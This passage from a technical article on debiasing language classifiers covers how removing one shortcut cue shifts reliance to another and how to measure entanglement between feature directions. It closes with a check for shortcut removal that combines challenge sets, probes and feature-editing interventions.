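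Ravichander and colleagues say that debiasing "consistently increases" reliance on the second cue. Reweighting and the product of experts did so on all six tasks, but confidence regularization lowered that reliance on three of them. Confidence regularization also removed less of the targeted cue on most tasks, leaving it at 0.68 for pronouns. Real artifacts are less separate than these planted cues, so the size of the shift may differ for them. Reliance also shifted in the same direction in DeBERTa-large, a newer model.

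They then removed the second cue from the data, leaving only the one that debiasing targeted. Debiasing still did not help on divisibility or pronouns, where accuracy stayed near 50%. On the easiest number task, reweighting raised accuracy from 86.7% to 95.5%. Debiasing can therefore help a model that is able to learn the task but has an easier shortcut. Description length predicted which number tasks were hard, rising from 3,877 for the easiest to 16,426 for divisibility. It did not predict difficulty on the language tasks, where it was 477 for the task BERT solved almost perfectly and 480 for pronouns.

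The best method also depended on the data. On the synonym task, deleting the examples with the cue did worst when the cue was common, because little training data remained. The product method and reweighting worked better with larger datasets. When Ravichander and colleagues added wrong labels, models trained with confidence regularization relied more on the targeted cue, while models trained with the other debiasing methods relied more on the second cue.

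### Measuring how entangled two features are

Whether a developer can erase a shortcut feature safely depends on how closely the model's representation ties it to features the task needs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats each feature as a direction in the space of vectors and calls two features entangled if their directions are not at right angles. For directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ of length one, the features are separate only if

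$$\langle f_1, f_2 \rangle = 0$$

If the dot product of two unit-length feature directions is 0.6, moving a vector one unit along the first also moves it 0.6 units along the second. In word vectors, for example, subtracting "man" from "doctor" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "nurse". Some entanglement between features may be inherent, since toxic text usually has a negative tone.

A developer could apply this measure to a shortcut by training one probe for overlap and another for entailment, then comparing their directions. If the product is large, erasing overlap is likely to damage the model's entailment judgements, as it did in Joshi and colleagues' experiment. The probes would need data in which overlap and entailment are uncorrelated, or the measure would partly reflect the artifact in the dataset.

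### What a careful check includes

The first part of the check is to test the model on several challenge sets, because two tests of the same heuristic can disagree. Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with MNLI development pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. On the pairs that are not entailments, RoBERTa scored 56.2% on HANS and 93.6% on MNLI, while BERT scored 12.9% and 82.5%. Many HANS pairs use constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives, so a low score there does not separate reliance on word overlap from difficulty with unfamiliar grammar. The tests should also cover cues that the debiasing did not target.

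The second part uses linear and non-linear probes, with the ordinary fine-tuned model and a model with random weights as baselines. The third is an intervention that changes the feature but not the correct label, like the edits Ravuru and Srivastava used to verify shortcuts. On MNLI, removing overlap lowered ordinary classifiers' probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points, depending on how strictly they defined overlap. Running the same edits on a model before and after debiasing would show how much its reliance on the feature had changed.

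| Probe | Effect of editing the feature out | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the feature easily | large | The model still relies on the feature |
| Reads the feature easily | small | The model represents the feature but relies on it little |
| Cannot read the feature | large | The feature is hidden from this kind of probe, or the edits changed something else |
| Cannot read the feature | small | The feature is gone, and accuracy on pairs that need it may have fallen |

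A fair comparison also needs control edits of similar size that leave the overlap in place.
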